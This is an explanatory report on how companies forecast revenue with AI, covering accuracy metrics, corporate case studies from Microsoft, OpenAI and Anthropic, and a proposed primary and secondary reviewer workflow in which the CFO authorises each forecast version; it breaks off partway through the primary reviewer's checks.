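# Human review of AI-generated financial forecasts: primary and secondary reviewers, escalation, and the CFO's authority over deployment

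## How companies forecast revenue, and what AI now does in the process

A revenue forecast is a company's estimate of its sales over a coming period, usually a quarter or a year. Managers rely on it when they decide how many people to hire, how much to spend and what to tell investors. Analysts in financial planning and analysis (FP&A), the finance team that builds budgets and forecasts, have long prepared it in spreadsheets. At a growing number of companies, AI software now produces the first version. During human review, people in finance check the software's figures, change them where they see reason to, and decide whether anyone may act on them.

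### From sales records to a decision

Companies rarely publish every step of a forecast, so tracing one number through the whole process requires combining several partial accounts. This section uses the invented example of a laboratory instrument maker that, in late June, is forecasting its revenue for July through September.

A company's revenue forecast starts from two sets of records. The general ledger, the company's accounting record, holds past revenue by product and region. The sales pipeline lists the deals that salespeople are still working on, each with an amount and an expected closing date. Salesforce's *Pipeline Forecasting Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how its widely used sales software turns this list into totals. Each open deal sits in a category that reflects the sales team's confidence in it (Pipeline, Best Case or Commit), and a won deal counts as Closed. In the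 guide's example every deal is worth $50, with four in Pipeline, three in Best Case, two in Commit and one Closed. By default the software adds categories together, so the "Commit Forecast" is $150 (Commit plus Closed) and the "Best Case Forecast" is $300 (Best Case plus Commit plus Closed). Sales managters can also adjust the forecasts of the people who report directly to them, so the total that reaches the head of sales may reflect personal judgements made at several levels.

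An FP&A analyst combines the two sources into a draft. For the instrument maker, suppose past patterns suggest $60 million from repeat orders and service contracts, and open deals should add $38 million, for a total of $98 million. A large company's draft is usually the sum of many smaller ones. Call, Hribar and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance*, surveyed 357 managers at companies listed in the United States. Over 90% rated individual business units' projections as very important to the company's internal forecast, while only a third said the same of industry and economic indicators. The work is slow. One chief financial officer (CFO) says in EY's *How CFOs plan to leverage AI for growth and productivity in 2026* that "it takes a quarter to forecast a quarter." FP&A teams spend 47% of their time collecting and checking data, according to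 a survey of 475 finance professionals that Rudakova (2026) describes in *Closing the AI Readiness Gap in 2026*.

Managers then go through the draft and add information the records lack. In the Association for Financial Professionals' case study *Incorporating AI into Revenue Forecasting* (2023), Amy Johnson, a former senior finance manager at Amazon, describes a meeting where this happens. Johnson asks anyone who wants to change the number for their reason and their data, and then several departments review the result and sign off on it together. At the instrument maker, the head of sales reports that a hospital group has postponed a $2 million order until October, so the draft forecast falls to $96 million.

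The CFO, who is responsible for the company's financial plans and reports, decides whether to authorise that figure. If the CFO authorises it, $96 million becomes the approved forecast, the version finance has cleared for use in decisions. Department heads base their spending on it, the board sees it, and the company uses it when speaking to investors. FP&A is responsible for the quality of the estimate until the CFO authorises it, while sales leaders are responsible for the state of the deals and for closing them.

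### Forecast, target, sales commit and guidance

By this stage the instrument maker has four different figures for the same quarter, and people in the company may call any of them "the number".

| Figure | Meaning | Who usually sets it | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | What the company expects | FP&A, with the CFO's approval | $96 million |
| Target | What management wants | Chief executive and board | $105 million |
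| Sales commit | What sales leaders have promised to deliver | Head of sales | $101 million |
| Guidance | What the company tells investors | CFO and chief executive | $93–97 million |

A forecast should be as accurate as the available information allows, while a goal is something managers would like to happen. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts, warns that businesses frequently confuse the two. Morlidge (2018) argues in *Morlidge's Little Book of Operational Forecasting* that a gap between them signals that the company needs to do something differently. The instrument maker's forecast is $9 million below its target, and the company could respond with a price change or a new campaign. If an analyst quietly raises the forecast to $105 million to please the chief executive, the shortfall remains but nobody has a reason to act on it.

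"Commit" has two meanings. In sales software it is a level of confidence. Packt's *Determining forecasts*, a guide to Salesforce, describes it as the amount "you are fairly sure you will close". *Sales forecast categories explained for RevOps teams*, from the software vendor Outreach, describes it as a salesperson's public commitment and the minimum that managers present to their superiors. The sales commit is that promise, and people whose pay depends on sales may have reasons to set it above or below what they privately expect. Many sales teams also promise bookings, the value of contracts signed, rather than revenue. A contract signed in September may bring in most of its revenue the following year, so finance has to convert bookings to revenue before it can compare the two.

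Companies deliberately issue guidance that differs from their internal forecasts. Among the managers whom Call and colleagues surveyed, 60% said they privately expected earnings above the midpoint of their published range, and fewer than 7% said they expected earnings below it. They leave a margin for error because a miss is damaging. They also overestimate their precision. Almost 90% were at least 70% confident that results would fall inside the first range they issued, but results at the same companies had done so only 31% of the time. The CFO approves guidance at 95% of the companies and the chief executive at 91%. The board or one of its committees approves it at half, and legal counsel takes part at 44%.

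### What a company stakes on the figure

Companies have to act before revenue arrives. A Purdue University text on forecasting gives the example of retailers, who choose how much to stock before they know what customers will buy. The same is true of decisions about raw materials, machinery and staff. Kannan (2026), head of sales finance at a large technology company, writes in *Building Trust in AI-Driven Revenue Forecasts* that leaders use the forecast to commit to headcount, investment and guidance.

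If the instrument maker hires and rents space for the $101 million that sales has promised, and revenue comes in at $96 million, salaries and rent stay the same, so much of the missing $5 million comes out of profit. A forecast that is too low does less visible damage, as the company buys too few parts and cannot fill some orders. Either mistake becomes harder to correct with time. In the survey of 475 finance professionals, 44% of organisations could plan with high confidence no more than three months ahead, and a new employee or a lease lasts much longer than that.

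Forecasts matter even more when companies make promises to investors. Call and colleagues found that 79% of managers thought it very important to meet their latest earnings guidance, compared with 62% for meeting analysts' consensus forecast. Some managers they interviewed added that employees' pay depended on results measured against guidance.

### Models that calculate and agents that assemble

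Two kinds of AI system now take part in this work. The older kind is a statistical or machine-learning model. It takes in numbers, chiefly past revenue, often with outside measures such as fuel prices or economic growth, and puts out a figure for each future period, sometimes with a range around it. One of the simplest methods, exponential smoothing, corrects its last forecast by a fraction of its last error:

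new forecast = α × latest actual + (1 − α) × previous forecast

With α at 0.3, a previous forecast of $90 million and an actual result of $100 million, the next forecast is $93 million. Machine-learning models find more complicated patterns, across thousands of customers if necessary. But *Forecasting*, a long review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), notes that simple methods are robust and less prone to overfitting, which means mistaking random variation in old data for a lasting pattern. The review also reports that combining forecasts from several different methods works well.

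A model built on history has no information about a new product, a price change or a move into a new region, so people have to add these to the forecast. Justin Croft of QueBIT, a consultancy, made this point in the AFP case study of an auto-parts retailer with $5 billion in annual revenue, which added petrol prices, miles driven and car sales to its forecasting model. Croft's team starts from a "pure AI" figure and labels it a first draft. That figure is the baseline, the forecast that a model or agent produces before any person changes it.

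The newer kind of system is an agent, which is a language model (the technology behind chatbots) with access to company data and other software. KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026) defines agentic AI as systems that plan, reason, act and learn with some or full autonomy to reach a goal. An analyst at the instrument maker might ask an agent, in ordinary words, for a third-quarter forecast. The agent could retrieve the ledger and pipeline data, run several statistical models, compare their accuracy on earlier quarters and pick one. It could then search the sales team's notes, find the hospital group's delay, propose cutting the forecast by $2 million and draft a one-page explanation for the CFO.

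The arithmetic in that example still comes from the statistical models. The agent contributes choices and text, which need different checks. An analyst who reruns exponential smoothing on the same data will get the same answer, but an agent may choose another data set or model the next time. Even a fluent explanation of the forecast does not prove that the calculation followed the reasons listed. In a survey of FP&A professionals covered in Accounting Today's *FP&A pros anticipate AI-driven headcount reductions*, AI was most often used for writing reports and commentary, at 57%, followed by spreadsheet automation at 48%.

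### Average error and bias

Whoever or whatever made the forecast, finance teams judge it against the actual figures. The usual yardstick is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of forecast errors as a share of the actual figures. With F for the forecast, A for the actual result and n for the number of periods:

MAPE = (100% ÷ n) × the sum of |F − A| ÷ A

The vertical bars remove the sign, so an error of 5% counts the same whether the forecast was too high or too low. Bias is the same average with the sign left in. A positive bias means forecasts are too high on average. In the example below, revenue is $100 million in every quarter, and two forecasters predict it.

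| Quarter | Forecast A | Error | Forecast B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $103m | +3% | $106m | +6% |
| 2 | $102m | +2% | $95m | −5% |
| 3 | $104m | +4% | $94m | −6% |
| 4 | $103m | +3% | $105m | +5% |
| **MAPE** | | **3%** | | **5.5%** |
| **Bias** | | **+3%** | | **0%** |

Forecast A has the lower MAPE, but it was too high every quarter and overstated the year's revenue by $12 million, while B's errors cancelled out. A company that set its annual payroll by A would have hired for sales that never came. Finance can often correct a consistent bias. Taking $3 million off each of A's forecasts would have cut its MAPE to 0.5%, though that correction is calculated with hindsight. Even an unbiased forecaster will miss in the same direction four times in a row about one time in eight, so a team needs more than a year of quarterly figures, or a breakdown by month or region, before it can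 be confident that the bias is real.

A headline accuracy figure does not show any of this. AFP reports that the auto-parts retailer's new forecast was more than 97% accurate by product category. If that means an average error under 3%, as it usually does, the retailer could still have been in forecaster A's position.

When many small forecasts are added up, independent errors largely cancel out, but bias remains. Kannan writes that an AI-driven forecast may come within 5% of the actual total while missing by as much as 25% on individual customers, because the misses offset one another at scale. If the forecasts for 1,000 customers of equal size were each typically off by 25%, independently of one another, the total would typically be off by less than 1%. A 5% miss on the total would suggest that a few large customers dominate it or that the model errs in the same direction on many accounts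 at once, as it might when the economy turns. Kannan recommends comparing forecasts with results regularly and recalibrating the model when its forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

### How many companies use AI to forecast

Surveys from 2026 differ widely on how many finance teams use AI for forecasting. One of the highest figures comes from the *2026 Global Finance Trends Survey Report* by the consulting firm Protiviti, which surveyed 902 finance leaders worldwide in the second quarter. Of these, 77% said their finance organisation used AI, and 76% of those users applied it to financial forecasting. That is about 59% of all respondents, up from roughly 42% a year earlier.

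The FP&A Trends Group's survey of 475 finance professionals suggests the opposite. *The Readiness Gap* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports the use of machine learning in forecasting at 12%, the highest in the survey's ten years, and the use of generative AI at 21% of FP&A teams. Chatterjee works for OneStream, the planning-software company that sponsored the survey and has little reason to understate adoption.

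Much of the gap between 59% and 12% probably exists because the surveys asked different questions. Protiviti asked about AI of any kind, so a company could answer yes if it used a chatbot to write the commentary on a spreadsheet forecast. The 12% covers only machine learning. The respondents also differ. CFOs and finance vice presidents make up 37% of Protiviti's respondents, while budgeting and planning managers, who work closest to the forecast, make up only 3%. The Hackett Group (2026), another consultancy, asked a stricter question about progress and got results between the two. It found 19% of organisations scaling AI for planning and forecasting and a further 22% piloting it, though its announcement does not give the number of respondents.

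Estimates of agent use vary even more. KPMG surveyed 1,013 senior leaders in March, and 53% placed their finance function at the scaling stage of agentic AI or beyond. That figure covers all of finance, and technology and financial companies make up 58% of the sample. Among FP&A teams, Chatterjee calls the use of agents mostly aspirational, and Rudakova reports that 15% of respondents expect to use them within six months. The evidence suggests that many large companies now use AI somewhere in forecasting, but fewer use models to produce the number, and fewer still use agents to run the process.

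Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Protiviti's survey respondents using AI somewhere in finance rose from 72% to 77%, but the share using it under a defined strategy fell from 27% to 14%.

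## How Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic use AI in their own finance teams

Surveys show how many finance teams use AI but little about how those teams divide the work. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have described their own practice in more detail. Microsoft's accounts go back to 2015 and include some measurements of accuracy, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's date from 2026 and include almost no such measurements. All three companies sell the kind of software they describe, and nearly all the information comes from their own employees.

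### Microsoft's first machine forecast

Microsoft's finance staff built their forecasts by hand until 2015, when the CFO, Amy Hood, borrowed a few data scientists from the company's cloud division. According to *Microsoft Finance ML Forecasting Journey* (Tokic, 2024), Hood wanted a machine-learning forecast of worldwide quarterly revenue for each major product to compare with the manual one. Where the two disagreed, finance staff had to adjust their figure or make sure they knew why it differed. For example, an analyst who knew that a large customer had cancelled could keep the manual figure.

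The machine forecast was off by about 1–2% on average, compared with 2–4% for the manual one. Tokic, who builds forecasting tools in Microsoft's finance department, does not say how many quarters those averages cover. He did not finish the department's training rotation until 2018, so this part of the history is probably second-hand.

### Three quarters against the experts

Two Microsoft employees who built forecasting models for the finance department published a more precise comparison in *Revenue Forecasting for Enterprise Products* (Gajewar and Bansal, 2017). Their method has two stages. First, three standard statistical methods, including exponential smoothing, forecast each region's revenue from its last 16 quarters. Then a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts revenue from those forecasts, the region's name, its recent revenue and the number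 of quarters ahead.

For the test against people, Gajewar and Bansal used worldwide revenue from products for large organisations, forecast one quarter ahead. They measured improvement as a share of the experts' error:

improvement = (expert error − machine error) ÷ expert error

They kept the errors themselves confidential, so the last column below assumes that the experts missed by 4% each time.

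| Quarter | Machine error compared with expert error | Machine error if experts missed by 4% |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2015 | 53% lower | 1.9% |
| January–March 2016 | 10% lower | 3.6% |
| April–June 2016 | 90% lower | 0.4% |

The actual errors, human and machine, were all below 5%. If the experts missed by only half a percent in the last quarter, the 90% improvement reduced the error by less than half a percentage point of revenue. Three wins in a row are also weak evidence that the machine is better, because it would win all three one time in eight even if the two forecasters were equally good.

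Two other factors may have distorted the comparison. Gajewar and Bansal say that field experts build their forecasts to fit their plans for the period, so some of the human error may come from that need to fit a plan. The models were also supplying forecasts to Microsoft's finance divisions during what seem to be the same three quarters, and the paper does not say whether the experts saw those forecasts before settling on their own.

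An earlier test, on the fiscal year that ended in June 2015, compared the random forest with a simpler statistical model. The random forest's error was 11% lower worldwide and 38% lower in the largest region, which had about 44% of revenue, but it was 94% and 167% higher in two small regions. A CFO looking at the total would have seen an improvement, while finance managers in those two regions would have received a much worse forecast.

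In the same test, worldwide forecasts made four quarters ahead had an error 77% lower than those made one quarter ahead, although forecasts normally get less accurate the further ahead they look. The four-quarter figure comes from a single quarter, and chance can strongly affect results from samples this small. Microsoft's finance team, including Hood, still adopted the models' forecasts, which by then covered divisions with more than half of the company's quarterly revenue.

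### Commercial Predict and the end of the country spreadsheets

Regional managers cannot use a worldwide total, even a good one, to see what to expect in one country. Microsoft's country-level detail came from its largest forecast, which finance staff in regional offices prepared three times a year. According to Tokic, dozens of teams each maintained their own Excel model, some so large that opening the file risked crashing the computer. The company combined the country forecasts into territories, then larger areas and finally a worldwide total, and senior finance leaders could change the number at every level. The process took a month or more each quarter, and Tokic writes that the forecast Hood finally saw was "something completely different" from what the country teams had created.

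Tokic thought that some of those changes improved the forecast but that too many people were making them. Microsoft's undated summary, *Financial forecasting*, refers to "layers of bias" and lists "gaming" among the faults of traditional forecasting. If three managers in turn each take 2% off to be safe, the CFO receives a figure almost 6% below the original. The CFO cannot tell how much of the cut reflects knowledge of the business and how much is caution, and may guess at an amount to add back.

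In 2017 a team in central finance built a single Excel model, Commercial Predict, to replace the separate ones. It offered several methods side by side. One multiplied the sales pipeline by the share of deals that had closed in similar past quarters. For the instrument maker in the earlier example, $95 million of open deals and a 40% closing rate would give the $38 million in its draft. Other methods extended past growth rates or used exponential smoothing. The pipeline method suited products that depend on a few big deals, and the statistical methods suited products with steady trends.

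The team first ran the model alongside the old process and compared the results. This is called shadow running when nobody uses the new system's output for decisions. According to Tokic, the new forecasts were at least as accurate as the old ones and took half the time. The regional offices still could not agree on how detailed the forecast should be, so senior finance leaders decided for them.

Engineers then turned the prototype into a proper tool, which Microsoft launched in 2018. Its steps show where the software stopped and people took over:

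1. Engineers loaded past revenue and pipeline data, ran every forecasting method in advance and stored the results in a central database.
2. A field finance analyst opened the tool in Excel and selected the countries, products and customer segments to forecast.
3. The analyst compared the methods, then chose one or combined several.
4. The analyst changed the result by hand to account for anything the methods could not know, such as a coming tax change.
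5. The analyst saved the final forecast to the database, where finance leaders could watch the total take shape, and exported it to the planning system.

The fourth step is an override, a change that a person makes to the baseline. The third step, choosing a method, gives the analyst almost as much influence. An analyst who wants a high number can pick the method that produces one, and the record will show no manual change. A company that tracks only overrides would miss this, so a reviewer also needs to know which methods the analyst rejected and what forecasts those methods produced.

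The forecast cycle fell from 21 business days to 10, the clearest gain in the whole history. The shorter cycle does not show whether the forecasts became more accurate, and Tokic gives no error figures for the tool after its launch. Tokic credits the tool with preventing the old layering of bias, but does not explain whether senior leaders lost the right to adjust the totals or made fewer adjustments.

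Microsoft puts the saving at $2.4 million a year, which looks like an estimate. Tokic calculates elsewhere in the series that forecasting costs Microsoft's finance department about $24 million a year, assuming that 40% of 5,000 employees spend 12 days a year on it at $1,000 a day. Tokic then says that the company's largest forecast process saves 10% of that, which is $2.4 million.

### From Finn to a forecasting agent

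Microsoft's finance department also has hundreds of smaller forecasts, too many for its data scientists to maintain. Tokic built Finn so that ordinary finance staff could run their own. A user uploads past figures and receives a machine-learning forecast. Finn launched in late 2019, moved to an internal website in 2021 and later supplied forecasts to Fusion, the broader planning tool developed from Commercial Predict. Microsoft has released the underlying code publicly.

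Getting people to rely on the forecasts was harder. Some teams used Finn for years, but only to check the forecasts they still prepared by hand. Tokic argues that such teams do the work twice and never get the benefit, and urges them to take a "leap of faith" and drop the manual version. The concern about duplicated work is fair, but a team that stops forecasting by hand also loses an independent figure that might reveal a mistake in the data or the model. It could keep some of that protection with little extra work by comparing Finn's forecast with a very simple one, such as last year's revenue plus average growth, and investigating large gaps.

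In 2024, Tokic wanted machine learning to do the first 80% of the work and people to do the last 20%, through manual adjustments that the software would track. The tracking was still a planned improvement.

In October 2025, *Finn Forecasting AI Agent Launch* (Tokic, 2025) introduced an agent that does much of the data scientist's work. It first checks the historical data for gaps, unusual values and seasonal patterns. It then chooses a combination of data and forecasting techniques, runs Finn and checks the back test, which measures how well the models would have predicted past periods. If the result is not good enough, the agent tries another combination. It stops when it reaches its limit on attempts, when its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) on past data falls below a target, or when it cannot come up with anything else to try. People set both the limit and the target.

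The agent can also run new data through models it has already trained, which cuts the running time by up to 90%. If accuracy has become much worse, it can start a new search, but only if the user has allowed that. It can also answer questions about a forecast, such as which outside variables the final model used, by writing and running code.

Tokic's announcement gives no accuracy results for the agent, and a reviewer would need to cover two weaknesses in the agent's stopping rule. First, an agent that tries 20 combinations and keeps the best is partly choosing the one that happened to fit past data by chance, so that combination's error on new data will probably be higher than in the back test. Finance can check this by holding back the most recent quarters until the search is over. Second, MAPE does not measure bias, so with a goal of 4% the agent could accept a model like forecaster A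 in the earlier example and reject one like the unbiased forecaster B.

Microsoft's *Financial Planning & Analysis*, a newer but undated overview, covers a wider range of tools. According to the overview, the finance department now reports and forecasts on 40 sales regions and thousands of products. Agents draft commentary on the monthly results, and a Revenue Planning Platform offers several forecasting methods with version control and role-based access. Together the tools have shortened the quarterly cycle by two weeks.

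One finance professional at Microsoft also built a forecasting model by describing it to GitHub Copilot, the company's AI programming assistant. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot Forecasting Model* claims about 98% accuracy for most of the more than 15 products covered. It does not define accuracy, and it attributes the strong results to "stable segments", where forecasting is easiest. Microsoft presents the model's ranges as "an additional decision signal" for teams, which is close to the role Hood gave the first machine forecast in 2015.

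### OpenAI's plan for a continuous forecast

OpenAI wants a forecast that updates itself as the business changes. Its finance team is building a live view that combines a statistical forecast with sales conversations, evidence about individual customer accounts, operating data and the team's own judgement. The company's CFO describes the design in *What building an AI-native finance function taught me*, an essay published in August (Friar, 2026).

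Friar gives the example of a customer commitment missing from the baseline. OpenAI's system finds the supporting evidence and calculates how an adjustment would change the quarter or the year. Finance staff then inspect the assumptions, compare scenarios and decide whether to update the approved forecast. At the instrument maker, no one could correct the draft until the head of sales mentioned the hospital group's postponed order in a meeting, whereas OpenAI's system is meant to find such news before anyone has to raise it.

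The design could introduce its own bias if the system finds good news more easily than bad. A new commitment usually leaves a trace, such as an email or a signed order, while a customer who is losing interest may just stop replying. Finance could then approve a series of well-supported increases and end up with a forecast that is too high. A reviewer could check for this by counting how many proposed changes raise the forecast and how many lower it.

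Friar's essay also recommends to other CFOs that "every change to an approved baseline", meaning the approved forecast, "should require finance authorization." Friar advises them to define what data an AI system may access, what it may do, when it needs approval and when someone should escalate a problem. Friar does not describe how OpenAI's software enforces the rule on baseline changes or who in finance gives the authorisation.

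Much of this was still unfinished in August. Friar calls automated forecasting "the destination" and says the team is still building towards it. The team was already using smaller tools. For example, a member of the finance team who had never programmed used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to turn the monthly advertising forecast into weekly and daily plans, with every figure linked to the approved model.

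In *What OpenAI's finance team is becoming in the age of AI*, the reporter Estrada (2026) covers a webinar given by three members of the team. One of them said that moving from spreadsheets to statistical forecasting had improved accuracy, though the article gives no figures. OpenAI's software speeds up the monthly close, the process of finalising the accounts, but the controller, who runs the accounting department, still signs off. The presenters described the work as "governed and auditable", but Estrada noticed that they spent little time on how anyone audits an agent's decisions.

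OpenAI has a commercial reason to present its finance team as a success. It shows 16 of the team's workflows on a page that invites readers to start using ChatGPT Work, which many of those workflows use. When Friar promoted the team's work on LinkedIn, the explanation was that "it matters that we lead by example" while helping other companies change how they work (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's CFO insists AI won't replace judgment*). In September, the company launched a version of ChatGPT for financial firms (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*).

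### Anthropic's first drafts

Anthropic has published more about explaining financial results than about forecasting them. *How Anthropic's finance team uses Claude to shape the narrative* (Fong, 2026) describes two regular tasks for which the corporate finance team uses Claude, the company's AI model. The article appeared on Anthropic's product blog in May and ends by inviting readers to try Claude Cowork, the tool Fong uses.

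To compare each month's results with the forecast, Fong puts the relevant table from the financial model into a document, links the background material and asks Claude for a first draft in the form "revenue was A against a forecast of B, a difference of C%, because of D". Fong then edits the text. The first three items are easy to check, since A comes from the accounts, B comes from the forecast and C is calculated from the two. D is harder to check because it is a claim about cause. If revenue fell short because a product launched late, but Claude blames a price change, every number in the sentence will still be correct. Anyone who uses that explanation to adjust the next forecast will carry the mistake into it.

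The other task is the quarterly slide deck for the CFO and the board. The figures keep changing until the morning the deck goes out, and several people edit it at once. Fong has Claude compare every number and claim with one agreed source and look for statements that contradict each other. Software suits this work because it can repeat the whole check after each change. But the check only finds inconsistencies, so it will miss a forecast that is wrong in the agreed source and on every slide. Fong says that using Claude across these tasks frees 10 to 20 hours a week.

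On a podcast the same month, Anthropic's CFO, Krishna Rao, said that the monthly review is "90 to 95% ready" before people work on it and that reports which once took hours now take 30 minutes, according to Business Today (2026). Rao's percentage could refer to the share of the text that survives editing, the share of the work already done, or a general impression. It doesn't show how serious the remaining problems are. In a review with 100 statements, the five that need fixing could be awkwardly phrased or could give incorrect explanations for a revenue shortfall.

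Anthropic has disclosed less about forecasting itself. Fong mentions that colleagues build interactive forecasting dashboards by describing what they want to Claude. The announcement for a June webinar, Anthropic's *How finance teams use Claude Cowork* (2026), lists rolling forecast updates (regular revisions that extend the forecast as time passes) among the tasks to be demonstrated. It leaves the "judgment calls that actually need a human" to people. Neither source explains how Anthropic produces its revenue forecast.

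### Who drafts, who changes and who signs

| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who or what drafts the number** | Statistical and machine-learning models, which an agent can now select | A statistical model, with evidence from sales and customer accounts | Undisclosed |
| **Who or what drafts the explanation** | Agents, for monthly results | AI, as part of a process still in development | Claude, for monthly results |
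| **Who may change the number** | Field finance staff, in Commercial Predict | Finance staff | Undisclosed |
| **Who signs the forecast** | Undisclosed | "Finance", with no role named | Undisclosed |

The three companies agree that software should prepare the first version and people should make the final judgement, but they are much less specific about who those people are. Microsoft names the group that could change a forecast in Commercial Predict, and OpenAI names the department that should authorise a change. None of the three mentions a second reviewer for a forecast or describes what happens when the person checking a figure disagrees with the person who wants to use it.

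The companies also do not publish the figures needed to judge whether their reviews work: how often reviewers miss an error in an AI draft, how often they reject a draft, and how large a discrepancy must be before it goes to someone more senior. Without the miss rate, Rao's 30 minutes is hard to interpret. Reviewers may finish quickly because the drafts contain few mistakes, or because they have begun to trust the drafts and read less carefully.

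Microsoft may already have the data to check whether its analysts' changes made forecasts more accurate. Commercial Predict stored the precomputed forecasts and the analysts' final versions in the same database, so if the company kept both, it could compare each with actual revenue. It has not published such a comparison.

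## Review before release: what the primary and secondary reviewer each do

Review before release means that no AI-generated forecast reaches its users until a named person has approved that exact version. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic don't specify in their published accounts who reviews a forecast, what they check or what their approval covers, so a company that adopts this rule has to decide these things itself. In the design described here, the primary reviewer is a named finance person who checks the forecast in detail and is accountable for its content. The secondary reviewer, who has wider financial authority, challenges both the forecast and the first review.

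No published standard covers the whole procedure. Parts of it appear in planning software, in guidance on internal controls, and in rules for auditors, bank models and government analysis. The sequence of states below and the split of checks between the two reviewers are inferred from those parts. The instrument maker's figures are still invented.

### Six states from draft to superseded

Budgeting software already moves plans through fixed states. Oracle's *Approval Unit States* describes a product in which part of a budget can begin in a "first pass", when anyone with write permission can enter data. Once that part is under review, only its current owner or an administrator can change the data. A reviewer can reject or approve it, and an owner can freeze it so that nobody can edit it. The software also keeps a history of each part's status, its owner, and what actions people took and when.

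An AI forecast needs two further states, released and superseded, because people can go on using a figure long after finance has replaced it.

| State | What goes in | Who acts | What they may decide | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Ledger and pipeline data up to a fixed date | An analyst, using a model or agent | Submit or rerun | Data, settings, model version, every run |
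| Primary review | The baseline and its evidence | Primary reviewer | Approve, approve with changes, return, escalate | Checks, errors found, each change and its reason |
| Secondary review | The version the primary reviewer approved, with notes | Secondary reviewer | Approve, return, escalate | Questions, answers, disagreements |
| Approved | The version both reviewers accepted | CFO or a delegate | Authorise or return | Name, time, version, permitted uses |
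| Released | The approved forecast | FP&A | Distribute, or withdraw after an error | Who received it and when |
| Superseded | A newer approved forecast | FP&A | Replace the old version | Date, reason, both versions |

At the instrument maker, an agent produces a $98 million baseline on 24 June. The primary reviewer, an FP&A manager, confirms that the hospital group has postponed its $2 million order. She or he approves the forecast with that change, which creates version 2 at $96 million. The secondary reviewer, the vice-president of finance, returns version 2 because it leaves out a price rise planned for August. The FP&A manager replies that the new prices will apply to orders that mostly ship in October. The vice-president accepts the answer and approves version 2, and the CFO authorises it on 29 June. Version 2 stays in use until the CFO authorises a new forecast in late July.

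When reviewers return a forecast, they explain why and send it to someone who can fix it. They escalate a disagreement by passing it to someone with more authority, under a rule set in advance.

The secondary reviewer cannot "approve with changes" in this design. If the vice-president typed in $95 million, nobody with a fresh view would check the new figure. Auditors of listed companies in the United States face the same problem. *AS 1220*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires a second senior auditor to review each audit before the firm issues its report. To stay objective, the second auditor should not make decisions for the audit team, and the partner who led the audit remains responsible for it. Similarly, a reviewer at the end of the approval path in Oracle's software can approve the data but cannot edit them. So the vice-president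 can ask for a lower figure, and the FP&A manager either makes the change or disputes it.

The audit standard also lets an audit firm's client use the report only after the second auditor has agreed that it can be issued. Applied to forecasts, this rule means that department heads receive no copies until the secondary reviewer has approved the release.

### Why approval covers one exact version

Suppose the CFO authorises a forecast of $96 million on Monday afternoon and the agent reads new pipeline data that night. On Tuesday the dashboard shows $97.4 million under the heading "approved forecast", although nobody has reviewed that figure, and a department head starts hiring based on it. The figure could also change without new data if the agent chose a different method.

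The company can prevent this by storing the forecast, its explanation and the data behind them as one frozen copy. The explanation belongs in the copy because a manager may act on the stated reason for a shortfall as well as on its size. The company can then calculate a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. *From AI to Accountable Decisions* (Byrne, 2026) describes a system that fingerprints the data, settings and code version of every run. Before a release, software can compare the outgoing file's fingerprint with that of the version the CFO authorised and block the release if they differ.

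An "approved" label in planning software does not guarantee any of this. Oracle notes that owners with write permission can edit data in the approved state. A company using such software should test whether an edit cancels the approval. If it doesn't, finance should freeze the data as soon as the CFO signs.

A new version does not always need a full new review. When an audit firm reissues a report and has to update its work for later events, the second auditor must approve it again but reviews only the matters connected with the update. The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guide to checking analysis, similarly advises checkers of repeated runs of the same analysis to concentrate on version control and on the data and settings for each run. A monthly refresh of the same model could therefore get a short review of what changed, while a new model would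 get a full review.

OpenAI's planned continuous forecast is compatible with this rule if the screen shows the live and approved figures separately, each with its date. People could watch the live figure all day but would commit money only on the basis of the approved one.

### What the system hands over with the number

A reviewer who receives only the figure "$98 million" can do little more than say whether it feels right. The system should provide at least seven other items with it.

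| Item | Instrument maker's draft | How it helps the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Data cut-off date | 24 June, 6 p.m. | Identifies later events that the forecast cannot include |
| Sources | General ledger, sales pipeline, service contracts | Allows a check of any figure against its origin |
| Model version | Model 4.2, agent settings of 3 June | Allows someone to rerun the forecast |
| Change since last forecast | From $94m to $98m: +$5m from new deals, −$1m from repeat orders | Directs attention to what moved |
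| Main drivers | 40% of $95m in open deals, plus $60m from repeat orders and service | Gives specific assumptions to test |
| Range | $92–104m, meant to contain the result eight times in ten | Helps test a decision against a bad quarter |
| Known gaps | No data from the Brazilian distributor since 10 June; August price rise left out | Identifies information that people must add |

The list draws partly on guidance from COSO, which is sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations and publishes the best-known framework for internal controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends that memos supporting a decision include the sources, the model or configuration version and the known limitations. Byrne's "evidence pack" for executives adds how recent the data is, results under adverse conditions and a log of who approved or overrode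 the recommendation. Neither includes the change since the last forecast, which may be the quickest guide to where an error could be. If a $4 million increase comes entirely from new deals, for example, the reviewer can check those deals first.

Byrne also includes the alternatives the system considered, which matter as much when an agent chooses the method as when an analyst does. If five methods produced forecasts of $91 million, $92 million, $93 million, $94 million and $98 million, a reviewer who sees only the $98 million forecast has no reason to ask why it is the highest.

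Software can check whether the package is complete before a person reviews it. In Byrne's system, a run with missing files, failed alerts or out-of-date data cannot count as evidence for a decision. Byrne developed these rules in a personal investment project called Home Hedge Fund and gives no results from a company's finance team, so the design is reasonable but has not been shown to improve forecasts. An agent checking for completeness can report that the Brazilian file is missing but cannot identify an event that nobody has written down.

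### The primary reviewer's checks

The primary reviewer first checks that the data are complete. The number and total value of open deals in the forecast should match the sales system at the cut-off date, and every region should have reported. Old data can be as harmful as missing data. COSO gives the example of a planning team whose AI-generated cash forecast used payment terms from an outdated customer contract, which distorted the estimate of available cash. The team then required its models to take payment terms from a current, checked set of contracts.

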